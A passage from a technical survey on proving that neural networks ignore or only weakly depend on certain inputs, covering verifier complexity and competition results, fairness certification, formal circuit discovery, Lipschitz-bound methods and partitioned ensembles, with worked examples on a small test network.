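Whole-number inputs needn't be difficult either, because the problem can be hard only when the weights are very large or very precise. Suppose a unit has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and its weights are whole numbers from −128 to 127. The possible totals span a range of at most 128,000, so a program can keep a table of the totals the unit can reach and update it once per input. That takes about 128 million simple steps, or well under a minute.

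Hidden layers make the problem hard again, even when the inputs are continuous. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems whose designer translates logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks with one hidden layer. The verifier's answer about each network is also the answer to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such puzzle.

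These results rule out a method that is quick on all networks, unless coNP-complete problems can be solved quickly, which most experts doubt. A particular network may still be easy to verify. The results also have little bearing on refuting a false claim, since one lucky guess can produce a counterexample. In practice, a verifier may run out of time, and its users can't reliably predict when this will happen.

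### Certifying that a decision ignores age or gender

The most direct work on proving that a network ignores an input comes from fairness research. In 2019, members of the group behind the input-usage analysis for Python published Libra, a tool for classifiers that work on tables of personal data. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019), in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, call a network *causally fair* if changing the sensitive inputs never changes its decision.

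In principle, Libra could run the same backward analysis as in the landing-alarm example, with one bucket for each decision, and look for overlaps. But the number of combinations of active and inactive units makes this impractical, so Libra first divides up the domain:

1. It splits the domain along the inputs that aren't sensitive, and uses intervals to find out which units have a fixed state in each part.
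2. If at most U units in a part have an unknown state, the part is ready for the backward analysis. Otherwise, Libra splits it again.
3. If a part would become narrower than a limit L, Libra sets it aside.
4. It groups the remaining parts by the states of their units, runs one backward analysis per group, and checks each part for overlaps. The groups don't depend on one another, so many processors can share the work.

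Urban and colleagues demonstrate this on a small network for credit decisions. Its inputs are the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it has two hidden layers of two units. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, the results are:

| Requested amount | Result | Share of the input space |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.54 | age never changes the decision | 54% |
| 0.54 to 0.75 | age can change the decision | 21% |
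| 0.75 to 1 | set aside | 25% |

A larger U or a smaller L would bring the last quarter into the analysis but require more computation. The certificate for the first 54% is valid either way, so a user who runs out of computing time still has a proven result. These percentages treat all inputs as equally common. If most applicants ask for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, age can matter for most of them. Libra can weight the percentages by how common each input is.

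Fairify, a later tool, translates the network into logical formulas and passes them to a general-purpose solver. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that Fairify could certify only networks with up to 100 units. On larger networks, it often reached a 30-minute limit after certifying none of the domain or only a tiny fraction of it. FairQuant is a competing tool, but the difficulty is plausible because, with exact formulas, the solver must deal with both states of every unit.

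Their own tool, FairQuant, gives up exactness for speed. It bounds the network's outputs for two sets of people that differ only in the protected attribute, such as all the women and all the men in a region. If the bounds guarantee that both sets get the same decision, the tool certifies the region. Otherwise, it splits the region along the attribute that seems to affect the output most and repeats the check on each part.

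In one example, a network uses an interview score of 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience to decide whom to hire. The 30 combinations of score and experience give 30 pairs of people who differ only in gender. FairQuant can't decide the whole domain at once, so it splits off the scores 4 and 5, where it certifies all 12 pairs, or 40% of the total. It then certifies the 6 pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%. The remaining pairs include a real violation, in which the network accepts a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience.

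FairQuant labels a network "unfair" only if the protected attribute changes the decision for every person in the domain. The hiring network would therefore be "undecided", even though its one violation refutes the claim that it ignores gender. The certified share is more informative than the verdict because it is a proven lower limit.

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on networks trained on four public datasets covering bank marketing, credit risk, income and reoffending. They report that it often finished in seconds and was several orders of magnitude faster than Fairify. They also gave the two-copy question to α,β-CROWN, the leading general verifier, which found counterexamples within seconds but was not effective at certifying fairness.

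This may be partly because general verifiers are mostly designed to prove *robustness*, the claim that small changes to one given input don't change its label. That claim covers only a tiny region of inputs, which usually all get the same label. A fairness claim covers all applicants, so the verifier has to compare people in pairs across a domain where the network accepts some and rejects others. Even a complete proof covers only the protected attribute itself, and a network could still use a postcode in its place.

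### How far current verifiers reach

The competition is the best public source on general verifiers. In 2025 it had 16 regular sets of problems and 9 additional ones, and seven tools completed it. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021. It settled 2,575 questions in the regular sets, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, while the second-place tool settled 2,437. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools have converged on the same approach, bounding the network with straight lines on a graphics processor and splitting where necessary.

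The networks varied greatly in size, as did the regions:

| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | everything, over the full range of states |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
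| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel, by 1/255 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | from one pixel to all of them, by small amounts |

The largest network in the table is about 35,000 times the size of the largest control network, but the properties checked on it cover only small changes to single images. A claim that a network ignores an input has to hold for all values of the other inputs. The control problems are the closest match to such a claim, and their networks are tiny. The number of parameters a verifier can handle is therefore of little use unless the size of the input region is also given.

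The competition already includes questions about two runs. In one set of problems, from database and video software, the task is to check whether a larger input always gives a larger output. This also requires comparing two inputs, so the standard file formats and tools can already express the two-copy question.

Recent improvements mostly reduce the computation needed for splitting. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adds a step to α,β-CROWN that removes parts of a region where the verifier has already ruled out a violation. The α,β-CROWN team reports that this reduced the problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems. However, one more unit whose state is unknown can double the number of cases and cancel such gains. The 2025 results appear to be the latest detailed ones, although VNN-COMP scheduled its next competition for July 2026.

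No one seems to have published a proof of this kind for a full language model. The competition's only text problems come from a classifier that screens messages, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then analyses only the small network that classifies those numbers, not the language model. For each of 1,080 boxes in this 30-dimensional space, it tries to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof doesn't cover a rewording if the language model places it outside the box.

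Several obstacles make it hard to scale these proofs up. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products less closely than they approximate a ReLU. The vision transformer problems use models cut to two or three layers with three attention heads and one standard component replaced, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The region is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token document has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replacements. To prove that a reply ignores the document, a verifier would have to cover all of them, for every possible version of the rest of the prompt.

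### Inputs that don't matter for one prediction

Even when we can't prove that a network never uses an input, we can often prove the narrower claim that some inputs could change without affecting one particular prediction. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) presents a tool that divides the inputs into an explanation and a set of irrelevant inputs. The irrelevant inputs can all change at the same time, each by up to ε, without moving the output by more than δ. For a classifier, δ is 0 and the label must stay the same.

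The method goes through the inputs one at a time and calls a verifier for each:

1. Hold the inputs that it hasn't yet checked, and those already in the explanation, at their current values.
2. Let the current input vary by up to ε, along with all the inputs already found irrelevant.
3. If the verifier proves that the output stays within δ, add the current input to the irrelevant group.
4. If it finds a counterexample, add the input to the explanation and keep the counterexample as an illustration of how the input can matter.

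An image with 1,000 pixels needs 1,000 verifier calls. If the verifier runs out of time on an input, adding that input to the explanation is safe, because the explanation may be larger than necessary but the claim about the irrelevant inputs is still true.

The test network outputs 12 at (2, 1, 5). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, changing x1 by 0.1 moves the output by 0.1, so x1 is irrelevant. If x1 and x2 both vary, the output can move by 1.1, so x2 goes into the explanation. If x1 and x3 both vary, it can move by only 0.1, so x3 is irrelevant too. The network uses x1 everywhere and ignores x3, yet both are classed as irrelevant because the effect of x1 is below the tolerance δ.

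The order of the checks can also decide whether an input is labeled irrelevant or part of the explanation. In the message with two forbidden words, suppose we first let the first token become any other word. The second token still triggers the flag, so the first is irrelevant. We then check the second token while letting both vary. The flag can now disappear, so the second token becomes the explanation. Checking them in the opposite order makes the first token the explanation. Both results are correct, but an "irrelevant" token here is only one that can't change the prediction while the explanation stays fixed, and the model may still use it.

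Wu and colleagues choose the order by estimating how sensitive the output is to each input, which tends to give small explanations. The final explanation is minimal, meaning that no single input can be removed from it, but a different order might give a smaller one. A proof can be more informative than a plausible guess, as their example of a handwritten 2 shows. The explanation includes many pixels of the digit, as a person would expect, but also some of the empty background. If pixels on the left were white, the digit might be a 0, so the network's answer depends on them being black.

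### Which internal parts a network needs

Verifiers can also determine which components inside a network matter. Researchers who study how networks work often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on some task. They replace the output of every other component with a constant, such as 0, and check that the results stay about the same. They usually check only a sample of inputs.

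Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a circuit with the full network using a proof instead of a sample. They join the two into one larger network with shared inputs, and use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ within a region. Their algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof succeeds.

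They compared this with the usual method on four small image classifiers, using 100 batches of images for each. The components were single units for handwritten digits, and image filters for the rest.

| Images | Time by sampling | Time with proof | Average size of circuit, sampling / proof | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% |
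| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% |

In every case, more than half of the sampled circuits failed, and the proven ones needed at most about three more components on average. Proving them took thousands of times longer, up to about 50 minutes per circuit, on networks far smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

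Setting the removed components to 0 is also somewhat arbitrary, because they might never output 0 in normal use. A stricter test lets them take any values they could take for inputs in a given region. Depending on the dataset, 38% to 58% of the circuits found by setting components to 0 passed this test. Circuits found using proofs always pass, but finding each one took up to 90 minutes.

A circuit can also seem as small as possible when a much smaller one exists. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components by exclusive or (XOR), in which two equal values cancel. The first component outputs x2, and the second and third both output x1. The circuit made of these three gives x2, because the two x1's cancel, and this matches the whole network's output. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, but removing the second and third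 together still gives x2. To rule out such cases, an algorithm has to consider removing several components at once, or use a test for which adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, combining their two tests has this property, so removing one component at a time is enough.

The test network has the same kind of cancellation, and it shows that a network can need a component without needing the input that component reads. All four ReLU units read x3, which has no effect on the output, yet removing one or more of them changes the function. Without ReLU(−x3), for instance, the output is wrong whenever x3 is negative. An exact circuit must therefore keep every unit that reads x3, so it can't reveal that x3 is unused.

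Conversely, a certified circuit can bound how much a network's output depends on an input. Suppose a circuit has no path from input i to its output, and its output is within δ of the full network's output throughout a region. If two points in the region differ only in input i, the circuit gives the same output for both. The network's output is within δ of that value at each point, so its two outputs differ by at most 2δ. The proof applies the wiring argument to the circuit and uses a verifier to bound the effect of everything the circuit leaves out.

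## Bounding how far each input can move the output

When a network does use an input, a certificate can still limit the size of the effect by bounding the sensitivity to that input. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network covers changes to all the inputs at once, so its value depends on how we combine those changes. For the test network, which equals x1 + 10·x2, the constants are:

| Distance between two sets of inputs | Lipschitz constant of N |
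|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 10 |
| Straight-line distance | √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05 |
| Largest change | 1 + 10 = 11 |

The sensitivity to one input is the same in all three rows, because only one input moves. It depends on units, since 0.01 per euro is 10 per thousand euros. When the model has several outputs, it also depends on how we measure the overall change in them. If an input raises each of four class scores by 3 per unit, its sensitivity is 12 if we add the changes, 6 if we use straight-line distance, and 3 if we take the largest change.

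Most of the research measures input changes by straight-line distance, and converting the resulting bound to one based on the largest change in any single input can make it much looser. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for converting. For an image of 784 pixels, a change of 0.1 in every pixel is a straight-line distance of 0.1·√784 = 2.8. A straight-line constant of L therefore guarantees only that the output moves by at most 28·L per unit of the largest pixel change.

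Any method for bounding the whole network also works for one input, if we hold the others fixed and delete their columns from the first layer's table of weights. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) present a method that lets the user choose which inputs and outputs a bound covers. They consider this choice crucial in control systems, where the outputs can be different physical quantities.

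### Multiplying layer norms

The *norm* of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the network's constant. Take the ReLU part of the test network, which is N without the term 10·x2. Its weights are as follows, with columns for x1 and x3 in the first layer:

```
first layer     second layer
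   1   1        1  -1  -1   1
  -1  -1
   0   1
   0  -1
```

If x1 changes by a and x3 by b, the four sums change by a + b, −(a + b), b and −b. The squared length of the change goes from a² + b² to 2(a + b)² + 2b². The ratio of the second to the first is at most 3 + √5 ≈ 5.24, so the first layer's norm is √5.24 ≈ 2.29. The second layer's norm is 2, and the product of the two norms is 4.58. The true constant is 1, because the ReLU part equals x1.

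For large layers, programs estimate the norm by the *power method*. They start with any change, pass it forwards and backwards through the weights, rescale it and repeat. If the starting change is in x1 alone, the estimates for the first layer are 1.41, 2.24, 2.287 and 2.288. All are too low, so a strict certificate has to add a margin for the remaining error. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extends the power method to convolutional layers, whose weight tables are often too large to write out.

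The product is loose because the change that one layer stretches most is usually not the one that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analyse an idealised case where each layer strongly stretches only one direction and these directions are random. In this case, the product is too high by a factor of about π for each layer of activations, which comes to about 100 for a network with five weight layers.

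An older bound by Combettes and Pesquet recovers some of this loss. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, which we can write as ½ + ½z, with z equal to −1 or 1. In a network with one hidden layer, half of the response then comes from the two weight tables multiplied together, as if there were no ReLU between them. In the test network, the contributions of x3 cancel, so that product is (2, 0), which has norm 2. The norm product, 4.58, limits the other half, so the bound is (2 + 4.58)/2 = 3.29.

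*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) proves this bound for other distances too. The bound has 2^ℓ terms for a network with ℓ hidden layers. Ten layers give 1,024 terms, which are easy to compute, but a hundred layers give about 10³⁰.

In some cases, Pintore and Després recommend measuring distance by the sum of the changes or by the largest change. Under these distances, replacing every weight with its absolute value leaves a layer's norm unchanged, which isn't true of straight-line distance. They prove that if you take the absolute values, multiply the tables and then take the norm, the bound is never worse than the product of the layers' norms. The calculation is the same as for Fuzz labels, and for the ReLU part it gives 2 for x1 and 4 for x3. With the largest change as the distance, the combined bound is 6, compared with 8 from the product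 of the norms.

### Intervals for the slopes

The interval method keeps the signs that absolute values discard. It bounds the slope of the output with respect to each input over a whole region:

1. Bound the sum that each unit receives, as a verifier does.
2. If the sum is always positive, give the unit the slope 1. If it is always negative, give it the slope 0. Otherwise, give it the interval from 0 to 1.
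3. Combine these slopes with the weights, layer by layer, using interval arithmetic.

If the final slope for an input lies between l and u, the sensitivity to that input is at most the larger of |l| and |u|.

Let d1 to d4 be the slopes of the four units in the test network. The slope for x1 is d1 + d2, and the slope for x3 is d1 + d2 − d3 − d4. The results for three regions are:

| Region | Slope for x1 | Slope for x3 |
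|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| x1 from 1 to 2, x3 strictly between −1 and 1 | 1 | −1 to 1 |
| x1 and x3 strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last region, x1 + x3 and x3 are both positive, so d1 and d3 are 1 and the other two slopes are 0. The slope for x3 is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, which certifies that x3 has no effect in that region. A smaller region tightens the bound because more units have a known state, so their slopes are numbers instead of intervals, and numbers of opposite sign can cancel. The interval method would need the case splits of the previous section to reach the same result over all inputs.

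The region must also include every point between the inputs that the claim compares. The function ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(x − 7) has slope 0 below 5 and above 7, but it rises from 0 to 2 in between. Checking the slope only below 5 and above 7 would suggest that x doesn't matter. Likewise, a yes-or-no field entered as 0 or 1 needs a slope bound over the whole range from 0 to 1, even though no record has a value in between.

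In deeper networks, the intervals tend to widen from layer to layer. One uncertain unit can affect many later slopes, and interval arithmetic lets it take a different value in each.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, considers how all the units respond together. Compare two runs of a network. Let v be the difference in the sum that a unit receives and y the difference in its output. For a ReLU, y never has the opposite sign to v and is never larger in size. Both facts fit into one inequality:

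y·(v − y) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for a non-negative multiplier tᵢ for each unit, and the smallest number ρ, such that

ρ·(input change)² − (output change)² ≥ 2·Σ tᵢ·yᵢ·(vᵢ − yᵢ)

for every input change and all values of the yᵢ, including impossible ones. In a real pair of runs, the right side is at least 0. The left side must then be at least 0 as well, so the output changes by at most √ρ times the input change. Finding the best multipliers is a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers can find the global optimum.

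For the ReLU part of the test network, multipliers of 2, 2, 4 and 4 give ρ = 8 and a bound of √8 ≈ 2.83. No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because the inequalities allow the first two units to pass on a change in full while the last two block it, which gives a slope of 2 for both inputs. Like the Fuzz rules, separate inequalities for each unit don't capture that the first two are never active together.

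The 2019 paper also describes a version with extra multipliers for pairs of units, but using one multiplier per unit is safer. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does this and notes that its statement of the theorem differs from the original in this respect.

The computation becomes slow for wide layers. On a nine-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Using a single multiplier for the whole larger layer reduced the time to 473 seconds. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units, they bounded five layers at a time and multiplied the bounds, which took 708 seconds. Multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

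*ECLipsE* (2024) splits the large problem into a series of small ones, one per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to the network's depth. Its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes the main version's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that the ECLipsE-Fast bound stays valid when its multipliers are scaled by any number c between 0 and 2. For the ReLU part of the test network, the original formula, which uses c = 1, gives a bound of 3.44, while c = 1.6 gives 2.96. A user can therefore try several values of c and keep the lowest bound.

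Syed and Hu also derive other formulas of this type. On four networks for handwritten digits, the best formula lowered the bound by 3% to 8%, in one case from 18.79 to 17.32. They compare upper bounds only with one another, so the results don't show how far any bound is from the true constant.

The table lists the results for the ReLU part over all inputs.

| Method | Both inputs | x1 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
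| Product of layer norms | 4.58 | 2.83 | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast, c = 1 | 3.44 | 2.45 | 2.83 |
| Combettes and Pesquet | 3.29 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Slope intervals | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per unit | 2.83 | 2 | 2 |
| True value | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Slope intervals do as well as LipSDP here only because the network has a single hidden layer. Of the methods in the table, only an exact calculation finds that x3 is unused.

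### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

The true constant of a ReLU network is the steepest slope in any of its activation regions. The test network has four regions, but the number can grow exponentially as units are added.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. As with the coNP-complete problems in the previous section, probably no method is fast on every such network.

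The Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even for a network that adds up the outputs of n ReLU units. Each active unit adds its weight vector to the network's gradient. If no unit's weight vector is a linear combination of the others', every set of active units occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector sum that any set produces. Adding all the vectors gives the longest sum if they point in similar directions, but if some oppose each other, there may be no faster way to find it than checking every set.

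Exact calculation is still possible for small networks. Xu and Sivaranjani mention a method that writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. If there are only a few inputs, one can also measure the slope on a fine grid of points. This gives a lower bound on the steepest slope, because the slope could be steeper between the points.

### How far the bounds are from the truth

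Scaman and Virmaux compared norm products with the steepest slopes they could find by search. The first two networks in the table have two inputs and 20 units per layer, and the others are convolutional networks for handwritten digits.

| Network | Layers | Upper bound (norm product) | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
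| Digits | 4 | 174 | 25.5 | 7 |
| Digits | 5 | 790 | 22.2 | 36 |
| Digits | 7 | 12,141 | 43.6 | 278 |
| Digits | 10 | 4.5 million | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

With only two inputs, the grid search comes close to the true constant, so nearly all of that gap comes from the loose upper bound. For the digit networks, the search itself probably missed steeper slopes. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the norm product is 36 million, and Scaman and Virmaux don't determine how far this exceeds the true constant.

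Their improved method, SeqLip, lowers the bound for the ten-layer digit network to 820,000. It looks for the worst combination of ReLU slopes between each pair of consecutive layers instead of multiplying separate norms. For layers of normal size, it uses a greedy search, which can miss the worst combination. The result may therefore be too low, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out, so it is an estimate rather than a certificate.

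Fazlyab and colleagues report that LipSDP almost matches the true constant on digit-recognition networks with five hidden layers. They base this on a comparison with the norm of all the weight tables multiplied together, which they describe as a lower bound on the true constant. But in ReLU networks, this norm can exceed the true constant. In the test network's ReLU part, the norm is 2 and the true constant is 1. The comparison is good evidence that LipSDP is much tighter than the product of the layers' norms, but it doesn't show that LipSDP is close to the true constant.

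The size of the bound determines whether a certificate is useful. Suppose a classifier's highest score leads the next by 5. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that no change shorter than 5/(√2·L) can alter the predicted class, where L is any valid upper bound. This guaranteed distance is 0.20 when L = 17.32, but less than a millionth when L = 4.5 million. If the true constant of that ten-layer network were 107.8, the distance would be 0.033, over 40,000 times the distance guaranteed with L = 4.5 million.

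Restricting the region is often the easiest way to get a useful bound. Xu and Sivaranjani's method takes a point and a radius, bounds how far each unit's sum can move within that radius, and uses the result to narrow the unit's possible slopes before moving to the next layer. If every unit in a layer has a fixed state, the method multiplies that layer's weights into the next layer's, so the bound accounts for any cancellation between them.

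For the ReLU part, with x1 = x3 = 0.5 and a radius of 0.4, the sum x1 + x3 stays between 0.43 and 1.57, and x3 stays between 0.1 and 0.9. All four units therefore have fixed states, so the combined weights are (1, 0) and the bound is exactly 1. Xu and Sivaranjani report a similar effect in their experiments, where the bounds approach the slope at the centre, the lowest value any valid bound could have, as the region shrinks. However, the certificate covers only inputs within the radius.

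### Training for a small constant

Developers can also control the constant during training. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews methods that limit the weights, the slopes, the activation functions, the margins between classes or the architecture. One of the simplest is *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by their norm. Every layer then has norm 1, so the product of the layers' norms is also 1.

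A small constant is meaningless without the scores it applies to. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 also divides its constant by 1,000 but changes none of its decisions. A better measure is how far an input can move before the decision changes.

The distance between examples with different correct answers limits what any training method can achieve. Suppose a lender should reject an applicant with an income of 29,900 and accept an otherwise identical one with an income of 30,100. No model can decide both cases correctly and also guarantee that income errors of up to 100 wouldn't change either decision, because it would have to both reject and accept an applicant with an income of 30,000. If many examples with different correct answers are close together, a developer must accept either more errors or weaker guarantees.

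Loose bounds can also make a network less sensitive than its certificate allows. Applying spectral normalisation to the ReLU part of the test network divides the weights by 2.29 and 2, which reduces the output from x1 to about 0.22·x1. The certificate allows a sensitivity of 1, but the network's sensitivity is less than a quarter of that. A steeper response would require different weights, which the limit may not permit.

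Fazlyab and colleagues measured the Lipschitz constants of digit classifiers trained with two methods for resisting small changes to images. Both methods gave lower constants than ordinary training, and in one comparison every network reached at least 95% accuracy. But when they made the training stricter for networks with 50 hidden units, accuracy fell along with the constant. A network may therefore lose little accuracy from a moderate reduction on an easy task like reading digits, but this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

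### Why attention has no finite constant

In 2021, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved that standard dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unbounded. At each position, an attention head computes a weighted average of the tokens. Each token's weight is proportional to e^s, where the score s is the product of the position's *query* and the token's *key*, both of which depend on the input.

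A head whose tokens are single numbers is enough to show the problem. Let the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens themselves. Suppose the text consists of c, −c and a last token t, and consider the output at the last position. If t = 0, all three scores are 0, so the head gives each token a weight of one third, and the output is 0. If t rises slightly, the weight shifts from −c to c at a rate that grows with c. The two tokens are also 2c apart, so the effect of each shift grows with c too. The slope of the output with respect to t is (1 + 2c²)/3:

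| c | Slope at t = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

As c has no upper limit, neither does the slope.

If every token in this example stays between −c and c, the slope of the output with respect to each token is bounded. The last token affects the output through its value, query and key, which contribute at most 1, c² and c²/2 to the slope, respectively. The total is therefore at most 1 + 1.5·c², which is 2.5 for c = 1 and 151 for c = 10. An earlier token has no influence through the query, so its limit is 1 + c²/2. In a real model, the bound also depends on the size of the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

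Most language models rescale their values before each attention layer, which limits their range. But rescaling divides by the spread of the values, so its slope is steep when they are nearly equal. Programs usually add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by 0. If that constant is 0.00001, the slope can reach 1/√0.00001 ≈ 316.

The bound also grows with depth. A transformer adds each block's output to its input. Even if every block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. With 32 attention blocks and 32 other blocks, the bound for the whole model is 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

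A designer could replace each addition with a weighted average, for example 63/64 of the input and 1/64 of the block's output. If every block still has a constant of 1, the whole model has a constant of at most 1. Just over a third of the original input would pass directly through all 64 averages. But each block could make only a small change, so the model would probably be less capable than an ordinary one of the same size.

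### What a bound could mean for text

A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and a Lipschitz bound applies to changes in those numbers. Tokens are discrete, so a user can't make arbitrarily small changes to them. If the nearest other token's embedding is at a distance of 1, a certificate for all changes up to 0.5 doesn't cover any change of wording.

A more useful unit of input change is one replaced token. If the model has a Lipschitz bound of L and any two embeddings are at most D apart, replacing one token moves the output by at most L·D. The largest possible movement is always finite for a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length, because there are only finitely many texts, but it is difficult to find a bound small enough to be informative.

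The output also needs a definition. A language model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. If replacing a word in the prompt moves each score by at most δ, each token's probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2δ). The exponent is 2δ because the token's own score and the total over all tokens each contribute up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the factor is about 1.1.

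Over a whole reply, these factors multiply, as they do for repeated queries in differential privacy. The probability of a particular 100-token reply could change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, the reply stays exactly the same as long as that token's score leads the next highest by more than 2δ at every step.

Counting replaced tokens still treats a change of spelling like a change of meaning. In *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026) propose measuring changes in chosen properties of the data instead. A program meets their condition with constant k if, whenever the properties of two inputs are a distance d apart, the properties of their outputs are at most k·d apart. Inputs with the same properties must therefore give outputs whose properties are at distance 0.

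One of their examples is a simple malware detector that counts how often the letter "a" occurs in a file, where "a" stands for a malicious pattern. Its verdict is the range that contains the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The relevant property of a file is its contents regardless of order, so rearranging the bytes must not affect the verdict. Suppose we measure a change in the input by the number of bytes replaced, and a change in the output by how many ranges the verdict moves. Replacing one byte can raise the count from 9 to 10 and move the verdict by one range, so k must be at least 1. A k of 1 is enough, because replacing n bytes changes the count by at most n and so can't move the verdict by more than n ranges.

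File length would not work as the property for the detector, since "aaaa" and "bbbb" have the same length but different counts. For a language model that answers questions about several documents, a suitable property might be the set of documents regardless of order. A certificate would then guarantee that reordering the documents does not change the answer.

Campion and colleagues give rules for proving such claims about ordinary programs step by step, much as type rules do for sensitivity. The constants of two steps can't always be multiplied, as ordinary Lipschitz constants can. If the first step guarantees only that its outputs have the same length, and the second counts the letter "a", the combined program has no guarantee. The rules therefore require the property one step preserves to be compatible with the property the next step relies on.

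## Building usage limits into a model

The methods so far try to bound what a finished network does. A designer can instead decide before training how much of a model each input can reach. Masks do this inside one network by removing connections. Several other designs divide the work among separate models, or separate parts of one model, and let each input reach only one or a few of them. The certificate then comes from counting the models or parts each input can reach, without analysing them.

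### One reader for each feature

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, apply this idea to the columns of a table and the pixels of an image. Their method, *feature partition aggregation*, divides the features among several submodels, giving each feature to exactly one. Each submodel trains on its own features and votes for a class, and the method predicts the class with the most votes.

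Changing one feature can change only one vote. At worst, a submodel switches from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by 2. So no change to r features can alter the prediction, where r is half the vote gap, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap counts as 1 smaller when calculating r.

Suppose 25 submodels, each reading different features, vote 17 to 8. The gap is 9, and each switched vote reduces it by 2, so the certificate is 4 features. Changing four features could make the vote 13 to 12, but changing a fifth could make it 12 to 13. If three submodels read each feature, changing one feature could switch three votes and reduce the gap by 6, so the certificate would fall to 1. Changing two features could switch six votes, and the original winner would lose 11 to 14.

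This argument doesn't depend on what happens inside a submodel, which may read its own features thousands of times. The submodels can therefore be decision trees as easily as neural networks, and computing a certificate takes no more work than making the prediction.

The certificate also covers training data. Suppose each column of a table comes from a different sensor, and an attacker controls one sensor. The attacker can falsify that column in every training row and in the new record, but only one submodel reads the column, so the damage is limited to one vote. Labels are an exception because every submodel trains on all of them, so one false label could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe variants that also divide the labels among the submodels.

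The code that prepares the data must preserve the partition. If a program computes two columns from the same sensor and gives them to different submodels, that sensor can change two votes. If it divides every pixel by the image's average brightness before splitting up the pixels, one pixel can change all the votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid a similar problem in training by blanking out the pixels a submodel isn't allowed to use before randomly cropping or flipping its images.

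A gap of 2 or more on one prediction proves that no single feature could have changed that decision. In a lending model, that includes the applicant's age. But the gap doesn't prove that the model ignores age, because another applicant's vote might be closer.

### What the partition costs

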